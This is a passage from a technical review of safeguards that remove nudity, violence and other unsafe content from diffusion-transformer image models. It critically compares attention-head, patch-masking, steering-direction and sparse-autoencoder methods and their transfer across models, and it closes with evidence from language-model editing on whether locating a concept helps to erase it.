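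The prototype for nudity was the average of vectors from 100 sexual prompts. These vectors were far more similar to this prototype than to the prototypes of the 100 objects, but part of that similarity arises because each vector was included in the average. The comparison also leaves out words like "swimmer" and "body", which are hard cases for a safeguard.

### From signature to safeguard

Their safeguard, AHV-D&S, scores every token in the prompt while the model runs. For a token with head vector $v$, the risk score in head $k$ is

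$$\Phi_k = \cos(v, r) - \beta_k \max_j \cos(v, s_j),\qquad \beta_k = 1 - \max(0, \hat s_k)$$

where $r$ is the prototype of a risky concept, the $s_j$ are the 100 object prototypes, and $\hat s_k$ is how much more sensitive the head is to the risky concept than to the average object. If the score is positive, the method subtracts $\alpha\Phi_k$ from the token's attention logits, the values that go into the softmax. The default $\alpha$ is 50.

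The factor $\beta_k$ makes the method stricter in sensitive heads. Suppose an ambiguous word has a similarity of 0.80 to the sexual prototype and 0.85 to the nearest object. In an ordinary head, $\beta_k$ is 1 and the score is −0.05, so the method leaves the word's logit unchanged. In a head with $\hat s_k = 0.1$, $\beta_k$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.035. The method then subtracts 1.75 from the logit, which cuts the word's weight to about 17% of its former size before the softmax rescales the row.

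The table shows the remaining risk as a share of the unmodified model's.

| Content and model | AHV-D&S | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, FLUX.1-dev | 45.9% | 61.3% (EraseAnything) |
| Blood, FLUX.1-dev | 33.4% | 75.2% (CASG) |
| Horror, FLUX.1-dev | 52.3% | 82.4% (CASG) |
| Weapons, FLUX.1-dev | 35.2% | 83.5% (UCE) |
| Drugs, FLUX.1-dev | 22.7% | 78.3% (EraseAnything) |
| Sexual, Qwen-Image | 38.0% | – |

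CASG, which pushes the latent toward safer content during generation, improves on other methods by a large margin, especially for weapons and drugs. But the risk prototypes for blood, horror, weapons and drugs came from T2I-RiskyPrompt, the dataset that also supplied the 1,000 test prompts. If some prompts were used for both, the figures for these four categories are too favourable.

Nearly half of the sexual detections remain, far short of the complete removal in the example. Detections of female breasts fell by slightly more than half, from 40.5% to 18.0% of the original total. But in the example, Zhang and colleagues chose the word by hand and cut it off entirely, while the safeguard has to recognise the risky words and only weakens them. Running the hand-chosen version on the same 100 prompts would distinguish cases where the safeguard missed the right words from cases where the heads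 had little effect.

On adversarial sexual prompts, Zhang and colleagues' erasure method left 40.9% of the risk for I2P, 28.3% for MMA-Diffusion, 59.1% for UnlearnDiff and 69.2% for Ring-A-Bell. They report these as the lowest figures on all four sets, which is true among the erasure methods, but a plain keyword filter they also tested left only 32.2% on Ring-A-Bell, less than half as much. Ring-A-Bell's prompts contain many explicit words, so a list of banned words catches most of them. The filter had almost no effect on the other three sets.

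The safeguard barely changed how well harmless pictures matched their captions. The CLIP score was 30.96 without it, 30.84 with the sexual prototype and 30.46 with the four other prototypes. Zhang and colleagues expect slight damage mainly for prompts about people. That seems likely, since the safe library consists of objects, and a word like "skin" in a soap advertisement may well be closer to the sexual prototype than to an object such as a teapot.

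Suppressing a painter's style worked similarly. The CLIP score for the suppressed style fell from 26.50 to 23.08, while the score for the other painters' styles fell only to 26.01.

### What the choice of heads and steps adds

Zhang and colleagues ran the safeguard with the head-specific $\beta_k$ and again with $\beta_k$ fixed at 1 in every head:

| Sexual risk remaining | $\alpha = 30$ | $\alpha = 300$ |
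|---|---|---|
| Same criterion in every head | 77.5% | 56.8% |
| Stricter criterion in sensitive heads | 63.1% | 29.7% |

This result seems to be good evidence that the sensitive heads matter, but the two versions also differ in how much they suppress. Lowering $\beta_k$ can only raise the risk score, so the head-specific version suppresses more words, and more strongly. A larger $\alpha$ can't make up the difference, because words with negative scores stay untouched at any $\alpha$. The gain might therefore come from a lower threshold rather than from the choice of heads. Lowering $\beta_k$ by the same amounts in random heads would be an easy way to settle the question. Harmless pictures also change more as $\alpha$ rises, which is a drawback of the strongest setting.

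Another ablation concerns the steps. The method keeps a running average of each token's head vector, in which a coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the current step:

$$v \leftarrow \gamma\, v_{\text{now}} + (1-\gamma)\, v$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the vector from step 1 is used for the whole run, and 43.2% of the unmodified model's sexual detections (about 111) remained. The share was 45.9% at the default of 0.2 and 49.5% when only the current step counted. The first two settings differ by three detections, so updating the vector during the run evidently adds no measurable benefit.

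At step 1 no image has formed yet, so the safeguard is mostly classifying the words of the prompt in context, and a prompt-only baseline might detect unsafe content equally well. The attention heads might still be the right place to intervene even if they aren't needed for detection.

### When the prompt reaches the picture

In joint attention, more attention to the image being generated leaves less for the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, measured how this balance changes across blocks and steps in FLUX.1-dev by averaging the attention between groups of tokens over ten varied prompts.

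In the double-stream blocks, text tokens and image tokens each attend mostly to tokens of their own type. The two types mix much more in the single-stream blocks, where attention between text and image dominates during the first three sampling steps. After that, the image tokens attend mostly to one another. Yang and colleagues conclude that unsafe content enters the image in the first three steps and that later steps amplify it.

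Their measure is an average per pair of tokens, which makes the prompt's share look larger than it is. A 1,024 × 1,024 picture has 4,096 image tokens, and the prompt has 512. If the average text token gets twice as much attention as the average image token, the text still gets only a fifth of the total. The measure also covers attention in general rather than tracking nudity or violence. The text can still matter after attention to it falls, as Han and Lee's late prompt switches suggest for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

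In the same study, adding noise to the text tokens' attention to each other in the first double-stream block produced plausible pictures that no longer matched the prompt. Disabling any one of the other 18 double-stream blocks made little difference, but disabling all 18 together again produced pictures that did not match the prompt. The single-stream blocks behaved the same way, except for the last, which affected colour and fine texture.

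These results consist of example images from ordinary prompts, but they fit the other two studies fairly well. The heads sensitive to "nude" are spread over about 22 blocks, so removing one block would leave most of them in place. Zarei and colleagues also usually had to change the prompt in several blocks to make the content disappear. Disabling blocks one at a time and checking for nudity would therefore probably reveal no important block, even if a small set of heads controlled nudity.

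### Masking unsafe patches

Yang and colleagues built a safeguard, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), that looks for unsafe patches in the picture rather than unsafe words in the prompt. They first generated two nude pictures and used a segmentation tool to outline the unclothed parts. At those positions, they saved the attention output of single-stream block 10 at the last denoising step. These saved vectors, 29 in all, are the anchors. In a new run, the method marks position $i$ as unsafe if

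$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{O_t(i)\cdot o_m}{\sqrt D} \ge \tau$$

where $O_t(i)$ is the block's attention output there, $o_m$ is an anchor, $D$ is the length of the vectors and $\tau$ is a threshold.

Averaging the dot products with the 29 anchors gives the same result as taking one dot product with the average anchor, so the detector is a linear probe whose weights come from averaging instead of training. This may explain why using anchors from more pictures hardly helped. The share of unsafe pictures was 9.4% with anchors from one picture, 9.3% with two and 8.9% with eight.

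Single-stream block 10 is the 29th block overall, just past the range where Zhang and colleagues found most of the heads sensitive to "nude". Yang and colleagues chose it because attention between text and image looked stable in the middle single-stream blocks. At this block, the probe has an accuracy of 98% for nudity and 88% for weapons, with false-positive rates on harmless captions of 6% and 18%. Using attention to the concept's word gave the same figures for weapons and a lower accuracy, 93%, for nudity.

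The method keeps the connected regions with the highest scores and then acts on the tokens inside them:

$$O_t(i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde O_t(i) + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

Here $\tilde O_t(i)$ is the output after the method has also weakened attention to the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. With $\alpha = 0.999$, noise replaces nearly all of the attention output for those patches. The method does this only in the early steps, and the later steps fill in the patches based on the surrounding image.

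On 854 sexual I2P prompts, UVR reduced the number of unsafe images from 207 to 40. Safe Latent Diffusion did nearly as well, with 46. The difference was much larger on 1,039 adversarial prompts, where UVR reduced the number from 449 to 97 and the best alternative, ESD, reduced it to 193.

Yang and colleagues report a 91% "erase rate" for UVR, which appears to be the share of all the adversarial prompts that produced a safe picture. The unmodified model already scores 57% on that measure. UVR removed 78% of the unmodified model's 449 unsafe pictures.

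Their ablation shows which parts of the method do the work:

| Unsafe pictures | Unmodified | Noise in early steps (default) | Noise in all steps | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 39.4% |
| Blood | 68% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 46.2% |
| Weapons | 72% | 40% | 35.5% | 63.1% |

Without noise, the method hardly reduces nudity. It removes nudity mainly by overwriting the patches. Weakening attention to the prompt, the step that the attention analysis most directly suggests, contributes little.

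In the column for all steps, blocking through to the end removed most of the blood and nudity that remained after blocking only the early steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unsafe content enters only at the start. The content may return from the prompt or from neighbouring patches once the noise stops, or noise in the late steps may just spoil the patches so that the detector no longer recognises them. CLIP scores can't distinguish these explanations because the scores come from harmless captions.

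For weapons, however, extending the noise to all steps barely helped, probably because the probe misses the weapon and so the noise never reaches it. The scoring may also be at fault. Yang and colleagues counted a weapon as present whenever the picture's CLIP similarity to a short phrase exceeded 0.25, and a picture of an unarmed soldier might pass that test.

### Pictures that start from another picture

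FLUX.1-kontext edits an existing picture according to an instruction. The reference picture's tokens join the text and the new image in joint attention, and Yang and colleagues found that the new image attends strongly to them through most of the run. Adding noise in the first few steps is therefore less useful here, and weakening attention contributes more. The method multiplies the attention logits between the unsafe patches and the reference by 0.2 in the core of the unsafe region and by 0.4 around it. This lowers only positive logits, because multiplying a negative logit by either factor raises it toward zero.

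The editing test used the 207 and 449 unsafe pictures from the earlier tests as references. Without a safeguard, 175 and 402 of the edited results were unsafe. UVR reduced these counts to 46 and 151. ESD, which fine-tunes the model's response to a word, reduced them to 94 and 397, so it had almost no effect on the second set. In editing, the instruction may only ask for a necklace while the nudity comes entirely from the reference picture, so the instruction would not activate heads that respond to "nude".

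## Whether the locations and directions hold across steps, prompts and models

Zhang and colleagues mapped the heads sensitive to "nude" with a single prompt, and Yang and colleagues built their nudity detector from two pictures made by one model. A service would have to rely on such findings for untested prompts. It would also have to repeat the search for every new model, unless the locations or steering directions carry over. There is more evidence on directions than on locations, because a direction takes minutes to compute and is easy to reuse.

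### Steering the text stream of FLUX

SHIFT, the method of Konovalova and colleagues, subtracts a steering direction from the text tokens in FLUX's 19 double-stream blocks. For nudity, they combined 15 descriptions of people with nine contexts to get 135 short prompts, then paired each with a copy ending in "nudity". One pair is "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They ran the model on both prompts from the same noise and averaged the difference between the text tokens after block $\ell$ at step $t$:

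$$\Delta X_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(X^{+}_{k,\ell,t} - X^{-}_{k,\ell,t}\right)$$

This gives a separate vector for each of the 512 token positions, and SHIFT scales each vector to length 1. During generation, it subtracts $\alpha$ times each position's vector from the token at that position, then restores the token's original length. It also steers the CLIP summary vector.

The strength $\alpha$ is the product of three numbers. The base strength $\gamma$ is fixed, usually at 225 or 250. The gate $c$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the word "nudity", limited to between 0 and 0.15. The third factor is roughly $p/(1-p)$, capped at 20, where $p$ is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the text tokens still contain the concept. With $\gamma = 225$, $c = 0.04$ and $p = 0.75$, the strength is 225 × 0.04 × 3 = 27. If the cosine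 similarity is zero or negative, $c$ is 0 and the tokens don't change.

Konovalova and colleagues also had to decide whether to correct what a block adds to the text tokens or the tokens that leave the block. Suppose a prompt for a nude person brings tokens $X_n$ into the block, which adds $R_n$, while a matching prompt for a clothed person brings $X_c$ and leads the block to add $R_c$. Correcting only the addition replaces $R_n$ with $R_c$ and gives

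$$X_n + R_c = (X_c + R_c) + (X_n - X_c)$$

The target is $X_c + R_c$, so the difference that was already in the tokens when they entered the block remains. Correcting the tokens after the block removes that too:

$$(X_n + R_n) - \big[(X_n + R_n) - (X_c + R_c)\big] = X_c + R_c$$

For one pair of prompts and one block, this correction is the same as patching the whole text stream with activations from the clothed run. SHIFT is less exact because it uses an average direction and steers all 19 blocks. After the first block is corrected, the second block receives corrected tokens, so subtracting the full difference again would overshoot. The derivation is a good reason to try this site, but an experiment is needed to show that it works better.

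In that experiment, steering after the block without the gate $c$ left 85 nudity detections on I2P, with an FID of 32.3. Steering the output of joint attention left 97, with an FID of 34.5. The unmodified model's FID was 31.6. For a weaker run of the attention version, the main comparison and an appendix report the same body-part counts but different FIDs, 33.9 and 68.7 respectively. It is therefore uncertain whether steering after the block preserves image quality better.

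In the main test on FLUX.1-schnell, SHIFT cut detections by 83%, from 612 to 105. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 190 to 22, while the male count rose from 10 to 12. On harmless captions, the FID rose only from 31.63 to 31.91, and the CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 31.50. SHIFT also cut detections on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 267 to 29.

### One direction works at every step, but the timing matters

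SHIFT computes its direction at step 1 and reuses it for the rest of the run. Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, and their evidence comes from erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy in four-step runs of FLUX.1-schnell. They measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the name, so a lower number means more complete removal:

| Blocks where text tokens are steered | Steps | Similarity to "Snoopy" |
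|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 28.0 |
| None, only the summary vector | All | 26.5 |
| 1–7 | All | 21.7 |
| 7–13 | All | 24.9 |
| 13–19 | All | 26.2 |
| All 19 | 1 and 2 | 18.8 |
| All 19 | 3 and 4 | 26.5 |
| All 19, direction from step 1 | All | 18.7 |
| All 19, new direction at each step | All | 18.7 |

Computing a new direction at each step worked no better than reusing the direction from step 1. But steering the tokens only at steps 3 and 4 achieved no more than steering the summary vector alone, so the choice of direction at those steps could hardly have affected the result. The comparison effectively tests whether the direction from step 1 still works at step 2.

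The directions change between steps. For at least one combination of concept and block, the cosine similarity between the directions at steps 1 and 2 was as low as 0.26, and similarity fell further at steps 3 and 4. Two random directions would have a similarity near 0, so even 0.26 is well above chance, but it is far below the 1 that an unchanging direction would give. The result supports reusing one direction while steering is effective.

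Steering can't start at just any step, since a safeguard that detected Snoopy at step 3 of 4 and only then began to subtract the direction would be too late. On FLUX.1-dev, applying the step-1 direction at all 28 steps reduced nudity detections from 605 to 152. Konovalova and colleagues compared steps only on the four-step model, so this result doesn't show how long the direction stays useful on FLUX.1-dev.

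Text steering probably stops working in later steps because the text tokens then have little effect on the image. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of FLUX.1-schnell that attributes the model's output to features in its text and image streams. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at step 1 to 5.4% at step 4. Editing the image features could still work in later steps. Cassano and colleagues removed bears and sandwiches from images generated by a U-Net model by steering only during the second half of the run.

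The block-by-block results have the same problem as Zarei and colleagues' prompt swaps in FLUX, because an edit to an early block also changes the text tokens in later blocks. Early edits would therefore tend to work better even if all the blocks used Snoopy's name equally.

Linear classifiers identified Snoopy perfectly from the text tokens in all 19 blocks, although steering worked much better in the early blocks. For "violence", their AUROC at step 1 rose from 83% in block 3 to 99% in block 18, and for "sexual" it stayed between 89% and 99%. The prompts contain the concept's word, so a prompt-only baseline would probably score highly too.

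### Prompts that never name the concept

The prompts used to compute the nudity direction are short and always end in the same word, unlike the prompts in I2P. To see whether this matters, Konovalova and colleagues split the FLUX.1-dev results into two groups. Steering cut detections from 61 to 6 (90%) on the 72 prompts that name nudity in some form, and from 544 to 146 (73%) on the other 4,631. The counts before steering are estimates, because the team took the total from another paper and divided it in the proportions of its own run. The direction is somewhat less effective on indirect prompts, but it does more than cancel one word.

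Other names for Snoopy gave a similar result. For "Charlie Brown's dog", CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" fell from 24.6 to 17.0, although Konovalova and colleagues had computed the direction only from prompts that used his name. They didn't test prompts optimised to defeat the method.

The gate may be weaker than the direction, because $c$ depends only on the prompt. If a prompt leads to nudity but its CLIP embedding doesn't resemble "nudity", the gate closes and SHIFT leaves the text tokens unchanged. Removing the gate on FLUX.1-dev reduced the remaining detections from 152 to 79. It also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions to 29.7, compared with 30.9 for the unmodified model.

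### Several patterns within one category

A word like "sexual" covers pictures that have little in common visually. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried to sort such pictures into patterns. They wrote 400 prompts for each unsafe category, and a version of each prompt without the unsafe content. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated four images from every prompt. They converted the images to CLIP embeddings, subtracted the safe embeddings from the unsafe ones, and grouped the differences into 16 clusters, whose centres are the prototypes.

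To interpret the prototypes, Cai and colleagues looked up the words with the most similar embeddings. Of the 16 prototypes for "sexual", four matched words for explicit nudity, three matched lingerie or swimwear, two matched men, and four matched artistic styles. The prototypes for "illegal activity" included drug dealing, gambling, locks and prison cells, masked figures and, in five cases, graffiti. Cai and colleagues suspect that captions in the training data often associate graffiti with vandalism.

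The 12 prototypes described for "violence" cover riots, police, contact sports and bar scenes, among other things. Only one has words like "bloody" and "gore" at the top of its word list, and none has a gun or a knife. A safeguard built on these prototypes might therefore miss weapons that appear without blood or a fight.

Cai and colleagues chose to use 16 clusters for each category, and the clustering algorithm would have returned 16 groups from any data, so the clusters don't show that the model has 16 patterns for each category. The matches to words are also loose, with cosine similarities of at most 0.23 for "sexual". The embeddings describe finished pictures, so they can't show whether lingerie and explicit nudity depend on different sites in the U-Net.

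A more useful test is whether the prototypes help remove unsafe content. Cai and colleagues learned a sequence of token vectors to match each prototype. During generation, they chose the prototype closest to the user's prompt and guided the noise estimate away from it, as in other negative guidance. Using 16 prototypes instead of one reduced detections of both "sexual" and "shocking" content. It also made the images match their prompts less well, so part of the reduction may come from changing the picture more rather than from better coverage.

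They also show examples in which two earlier methods, SAFREE and TRCE, removed bloodshed but left a gunfight and a riot. On I2P's violence prompts, however, prototypes did only slightly better than these methods. Q16 flagged 40.1% of the unmodified model's pictures, 9.6% with SAFREE, 6.2% with TRCE and 5.8% with prototypes. I2P may contain too few gunfights and riots for the difference to appear, or the examples may be unusual.

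### What an average direction can miss

A hypothetical example shows the case for using several directions instead of one average. Suppose that removing blood requires moving an activation by (−4, 0), and removing a gun requires moving it by (0, −4). With equal numbers of pairs, the average is (−2, −2). In a bloody picture, this makes half the necessary correction and an equally large change unrelated to blood. Doubling the strength completes the correction but also doubles the unrelated change. If the two corrections were equal and opposite, the average would be zero.

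Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used artificial two-dimensional data in which two unsafe clusters had to move in conflicting directions. Methods that applied one linear map to all points scattered the clusters, while a small neural network learned to move each cluster to its own target. This shows that an average direction can fail, but it doesn't show that unsafe activations in a real image model are arranged this way.

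Their method for image models, Conditioned Activation Transport, uses such a network. It averages the tokens at a layer to get $\bar z$ and changes each token $z$ to

$$z' = z + \alpha\, C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z) - \bar z\big)$$

The method trains $T$ to turn the activations of an unsafe prompt into those of its safe counterpart and to leave safe activations unchanged. In one version, the gate $C$ is 1 if $\bar z$ lies close to the known unsafe examples and 0 otherwise. The distance accounts for how widely the examples spread in each direction. The method calculates the gate separately at each steered layer and step, because unsafe content may become recognisable only deep in the network. SHIFT, by contrast, fixes its gate $c$ before generation starts.

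Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that the method works on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and on Infinity, which doesn't use diffusion.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' training set contains 2,300 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, 100 for each of 23 subcategories. The "violence" category has subcategories for physical harm, abuse, bloody content, self-harm and torture. There is no subcategory for weapons. A language model wrote the pairs, and the researchers required the two prompts in each pair to have similar text embeddings. Some pairs still differ in more than the unsafe element. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a tourist posing in a replica pillory at a fair, and the unsafe prompt describes a medieval peasant bleeding in a pillory as a mob throws rocks. A correction learned from such pairs may also remove crowds or medieval clothing.

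### Are the directions for different categories the same?

Konovalova and colleagues found that six of the unsafe categories had very similar directions in FLUX.1-schnell. The cosine similarity between any two was at least 0.81 and averaged 0.89. Their similarities with the directions for ordinary objects were slightly negative. If the six directions are similar because of what the categories share, one direction could cover most unsafe content.

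The way the prompts were written could also explain this result. All the unsafe categories used the same 135 descriptions of people, with only the last word or phrase changed, while the object prompts followed a different template. Adding any word after a comma may shift the text tokens similarly. An easy control would be to add "sunshine" to the same 135 descriptions. If its direction also had a similarity near 0.9, the original result would be little evidence about unsafe content.

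Subtracting the directions for all seven I2P categories together reduced unsafe output broadly. The share of inappropriate images fell from 36.0% to 7.7% for violence prompts and from 50.7% to 20.8% for sexual prompts. These results don't show whether subtracting a single category's direction would have been enough. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Choi and colleagues found that guidance against nudity hardly reduced violence, which suggests that the categories are at least partly separate in that model.

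A direction computed from the single word "violence" can't show whether riots, wounds and guns need different corrections. Researchers could test this better by computing a direction for each of the 23 subcategories, comparing the directions, and measuring how well the one for bloody content reduces depictions of torture, explosions or nudity.

### Reusing a dictionary of features for a new category

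Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether sparse features learned from some kinds of unsafe content can help with another. Their method, SafeDIG, trains a sparse autoencoder on six I2P categories and then adapts it to sexual content. The training data are differences $a$ between the activations for a safe prompt and a harmful one. To adapt the autoencoder, they keep the encoder $E$ and refit the decoder $D$. Leaving out a term for stability, the decoder minimises

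$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - D(E(a))\rVert^2$$

on pairs from the new category.

They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it:

| Unsafe images | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after | SD 3.5 Large, before | SD 3.5 Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (new category) | 16.5% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 16.2% |
| Violence (original category) | 23.7% | 9.6% | 49.3% | 27.2% |
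| All seven categories | 24.7% | 11.5% | 45.7% | 25.7% |

On both models, the reduction for sexual content is close to the average for all categories, so the old features seem useful for the new category. Xue and colleagues still needed examples of sexual content to refit the decoder, so the result supports reusing part of the autoencoder but not applying a finished safeguard to a category absent from its training data.

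Xue and colleagues also argue against choosing one layer for every purpose. In their account, the text encoder handles the meaning of the prompt, the double-stream blocks connect that meaning to the image, and the single-stream blocks work on layout and texture. Editing the text may not be enough once the image tokens contain the concept, and a late edit may damage visual detail, so they consider the double-stream blocks the best compromise in many cases.

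SafeDIG therefore scores the candidate positions before training. A position scores higher if the difference between safe and harmful activations there resembles the category's text embedding and the image tokens, and if the proposed edit varies little between prompts and steps. It scores lower if the edit is large or slow. The score accounts for variation between prompts, but a position that does well on average can still do poorly on some prompts.

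### Nudity, blood and weapons compared

Two of the safeguards for FLUX.1-dev have separate results for all three kinds of content, shown here as the share of unsafe output that remains:

| Share remaining | Nudity or sexual content | Blood | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking unsafe patches (Yang, Li and colleagues) | 22% | 49% | 56% |
| Weakening risky words in attention heads (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | 46% | 33% | 35% |

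Nudity was the easiest content to remove by masking patches but the hardest to remove by weakening words. This may be due to how the methods work. Masking uses a probe to locate the unsafe part of the image, and the probe recognised nudity better than weapons. Weakening words requires locating the unsafe part of the prompt, which is probably easier when the prompt mentions a gun than when it only hints at nudity. The two studies also used different prompts and detectors, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

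The difference therefore doesn't show whether weapons are more or less spread out in the model than nudity. Yang and colleagues used the same block for nudity and weapons, and the head map in Zhang and colleagues' example was for "nude". A direct test would rank the heads for "nude", "blood" and "gun" in matched prompts and compare the top 68.

### Directions that transfer to another model

FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev have matching blocks, so a direction computed on one can be used in the other without conversion. Konovalova and colleagues used the nudity direction from FLUX.1-schnell in FLUX.1-dev, and it worked almost as well as one computed on FLUX.1-dev itself. With the gate, 156 of 605 detections remained, compared with 152 for FLUX.1-dev's own direction. Without the gate, the counts were 83 and 79.

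The two nudity directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 over the 19 blocks, and at least 0.54 in each. The similarity between nudity and a different concept was 0.25. Steering evidently works despite the differences between the two nudity directions.

The text encoders may account for much of this transfer. Both models receive the same encoded prompt, so part of the difference between "a girl" and "a girl, nudity" is identical before either network processes it. Steering with the raw difference in the encoders' output would show how much the blocks add.

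Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested transfer between models with different architectures. They used 1,000 of the pairs collected by Chrabąszcz and colleagues to compute a safety direction $v_s$, the average difference between the activations of a language model, such as Llama 3.1, on safe and unsafe prompts. They then ran harmless prompts through both the language model and the image model's text encoder, and fitted a map $T$ from the language model's activations to the text encoder's. Applying $T$ to $v_s$ gives a direction for the image model.

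The map may stretch or shrink directions, so they set the length separately:

$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\lVert T(v_s)\rVert}$$

Here $\beta$ is the typical length of the centred activations for harmless prompts in the text encoder, divided by the typical length in the language model. If those lengths are 50 and 10, $\beta$ is 5, and a safety direction of length 3 is scaled to length 15. The method multiplies the scaled direction by a chosen strength and adds it to every token the encoder produces.

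Poppi and colleagues report that the transferred directions reduced unsafe output in FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo about as well as directions learned from unsafe prompts on the target model, with a similar effect on quality. A developer could therefore protect a new model without collecting unsafe data for it.

This result is impressive in practice, but it is evidence about text encoders, not the denoiser. Poppi and colleagues change the output of the text encoder, which in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo comes from the Qwen family of language models. In FLUX they change only the output of T5, which was also trained on text. The experiment shows that different language models represent unsafe descriptions in similar ways. It doesn't test whether two denoisers represent nudity in similar ways once an image has begun to form.

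They also computed a separate direction for each of six categories, and these directions can be averaged. Averaging all six probably gives something close to the original single direction, so separate directions should help mainly when the developer chooses which ones to apply.

### Sites are harder to transfer

A layer number identifies a location only within one architecture. The best cross-attention layers for objects and styles vary even between versions of Stable Diffusion, and the weights that CAD deletes are specific to one trained model. Zhang and colleagues' safeguard also worked on Qwen-Image, but a model with different heads needs its own head vectors. FlowGuard avoids the problem by classifying decoded images, but it can't show which layers to edit.

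Researchers could properly test whether the locations hold across models by comparing models that share an architecture, like the two versions of FLUX.1. They could rank the heads for "nude" in both, measure the overlap, and intervene in one model at the heads found in the other. SHIFT's transfer doesn't answer this question because it steered every double-stream block in both models.

Most studies haven't compared sites even between prompts in the same model. In Zhang and colleagues' classification results, prompts naming the same object usually had similar head vectors. This indirectly suggests that each word has a stable pattern, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of unsafe content that the prompt never names. The table lists the sites that the main studies reported, with steps numbered from the noisiest.

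| Study | Model | Content | Reported site | Steps | Sites compared between prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu, Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Objects, style, colour, action | First self-attention layer of the text encoder; many U-Net layers | All | None reported |
| Basu, Rezaei and colleagues | SD 1.5, 2.1, XL, DeepFloyd | Objects, styles, facts | Two to five adjacent cross-attention layers | All | Partly; they varied in DeepFloyd |
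| Dong and colleagues | Kosmos-G with SD 1.5 | Objects, styles | Cross-attention outputs | Mostly the first half of 50 | None reported |
| Chavhan and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Nudity, styles, objects | Weights in all 16 feed-forward layers | Selected at the first 9 of 50, deleted at all | None reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SD 1.4 | Nudity, objects | 0.075% of linear-layer weights for nudity | Averaged over noise levels | None reported |
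| Cywiński and Deja | SD 1.4 | Nudity | Features in block up.1.1 | All, with features chosen at each step | None reported |
| Cassano and colleagues | SD 1.4 | Nudity | One or two features in block up.1.1 | Not separated | None reported |
| Zarei and colleagues | PixArt-α, SANA, FLUX | Six kinds, including unsafe content | A few top-ranked blocks | All | Partly; more consistent in SANA than in PixArt-α |
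| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | "Nude" | Heads mainly in blocks 6–27 | Averaged over all | Indirectly, for ordinary objects |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Nudity, blood, weapons | Single-stream block 10 for detection | Early steps | None reported |
| Konovalova and colleagues | FLUX.1-schnell | Snoopy | Text tokens after double-stream blocks, especially 1–7 | 1 and 2 of 4 | None reported |
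| Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, SD 3.5 Large | Seven I2P categories | Position with the highest score | Range set in advance | Variation lowers the score |

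## Whether locating a concept improves or outlasts other ways of removing it

Researchers who look for where a diffusion model encodes nudity usually hope to edit the concept there. This relies on the testable claim that the same edit removes more of the concept, or does less harm to other pictures, at the located sites than at any others. A successful edit at a located site doesn't confirm the claim, because the edit might have worked just as well somewhere else. Hase and colleagues pointed this out for language models and then compared edits at located sites with edits elsewhere.

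### The precedent from language models

They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. For each fact, causal tracing measured how far the activations around each feed-forward layer could restore the right answer. Hase and colleagues then edited nine layers, one at a time, to make the model give a false answer such as "Sweden". With $p$ as the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit by

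$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.82 scores 0.72/0.90, or 0.8.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to change by editing that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for the editing method (ROME), and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

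That version of the test was a little unfair to tracing because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left few failures to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects that one bad layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance was still unexplained.

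They suggest that because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, a strong edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact, but editing requires finding a place where a change will override the other contributions, and many places may work. They limit the conclusion to short factual prompts and to the two models and few methods they tried.

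Later results on language models are mixed. *CLUE* (2025) reports that erasure methods that first locate the relevant weights preserve a model's other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune without locating them. But the two kinds of method also change the weights differently, so the advantage may not come from locating them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three erasure algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Under all three algorithms, models whose unwanted knowledge was less entangled with the rest gave a better trade-off between erasing that knowledge and preserving the rest, so some of the damage seems to depend on the entanglement. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats location as one factor in choosing which weights to update.

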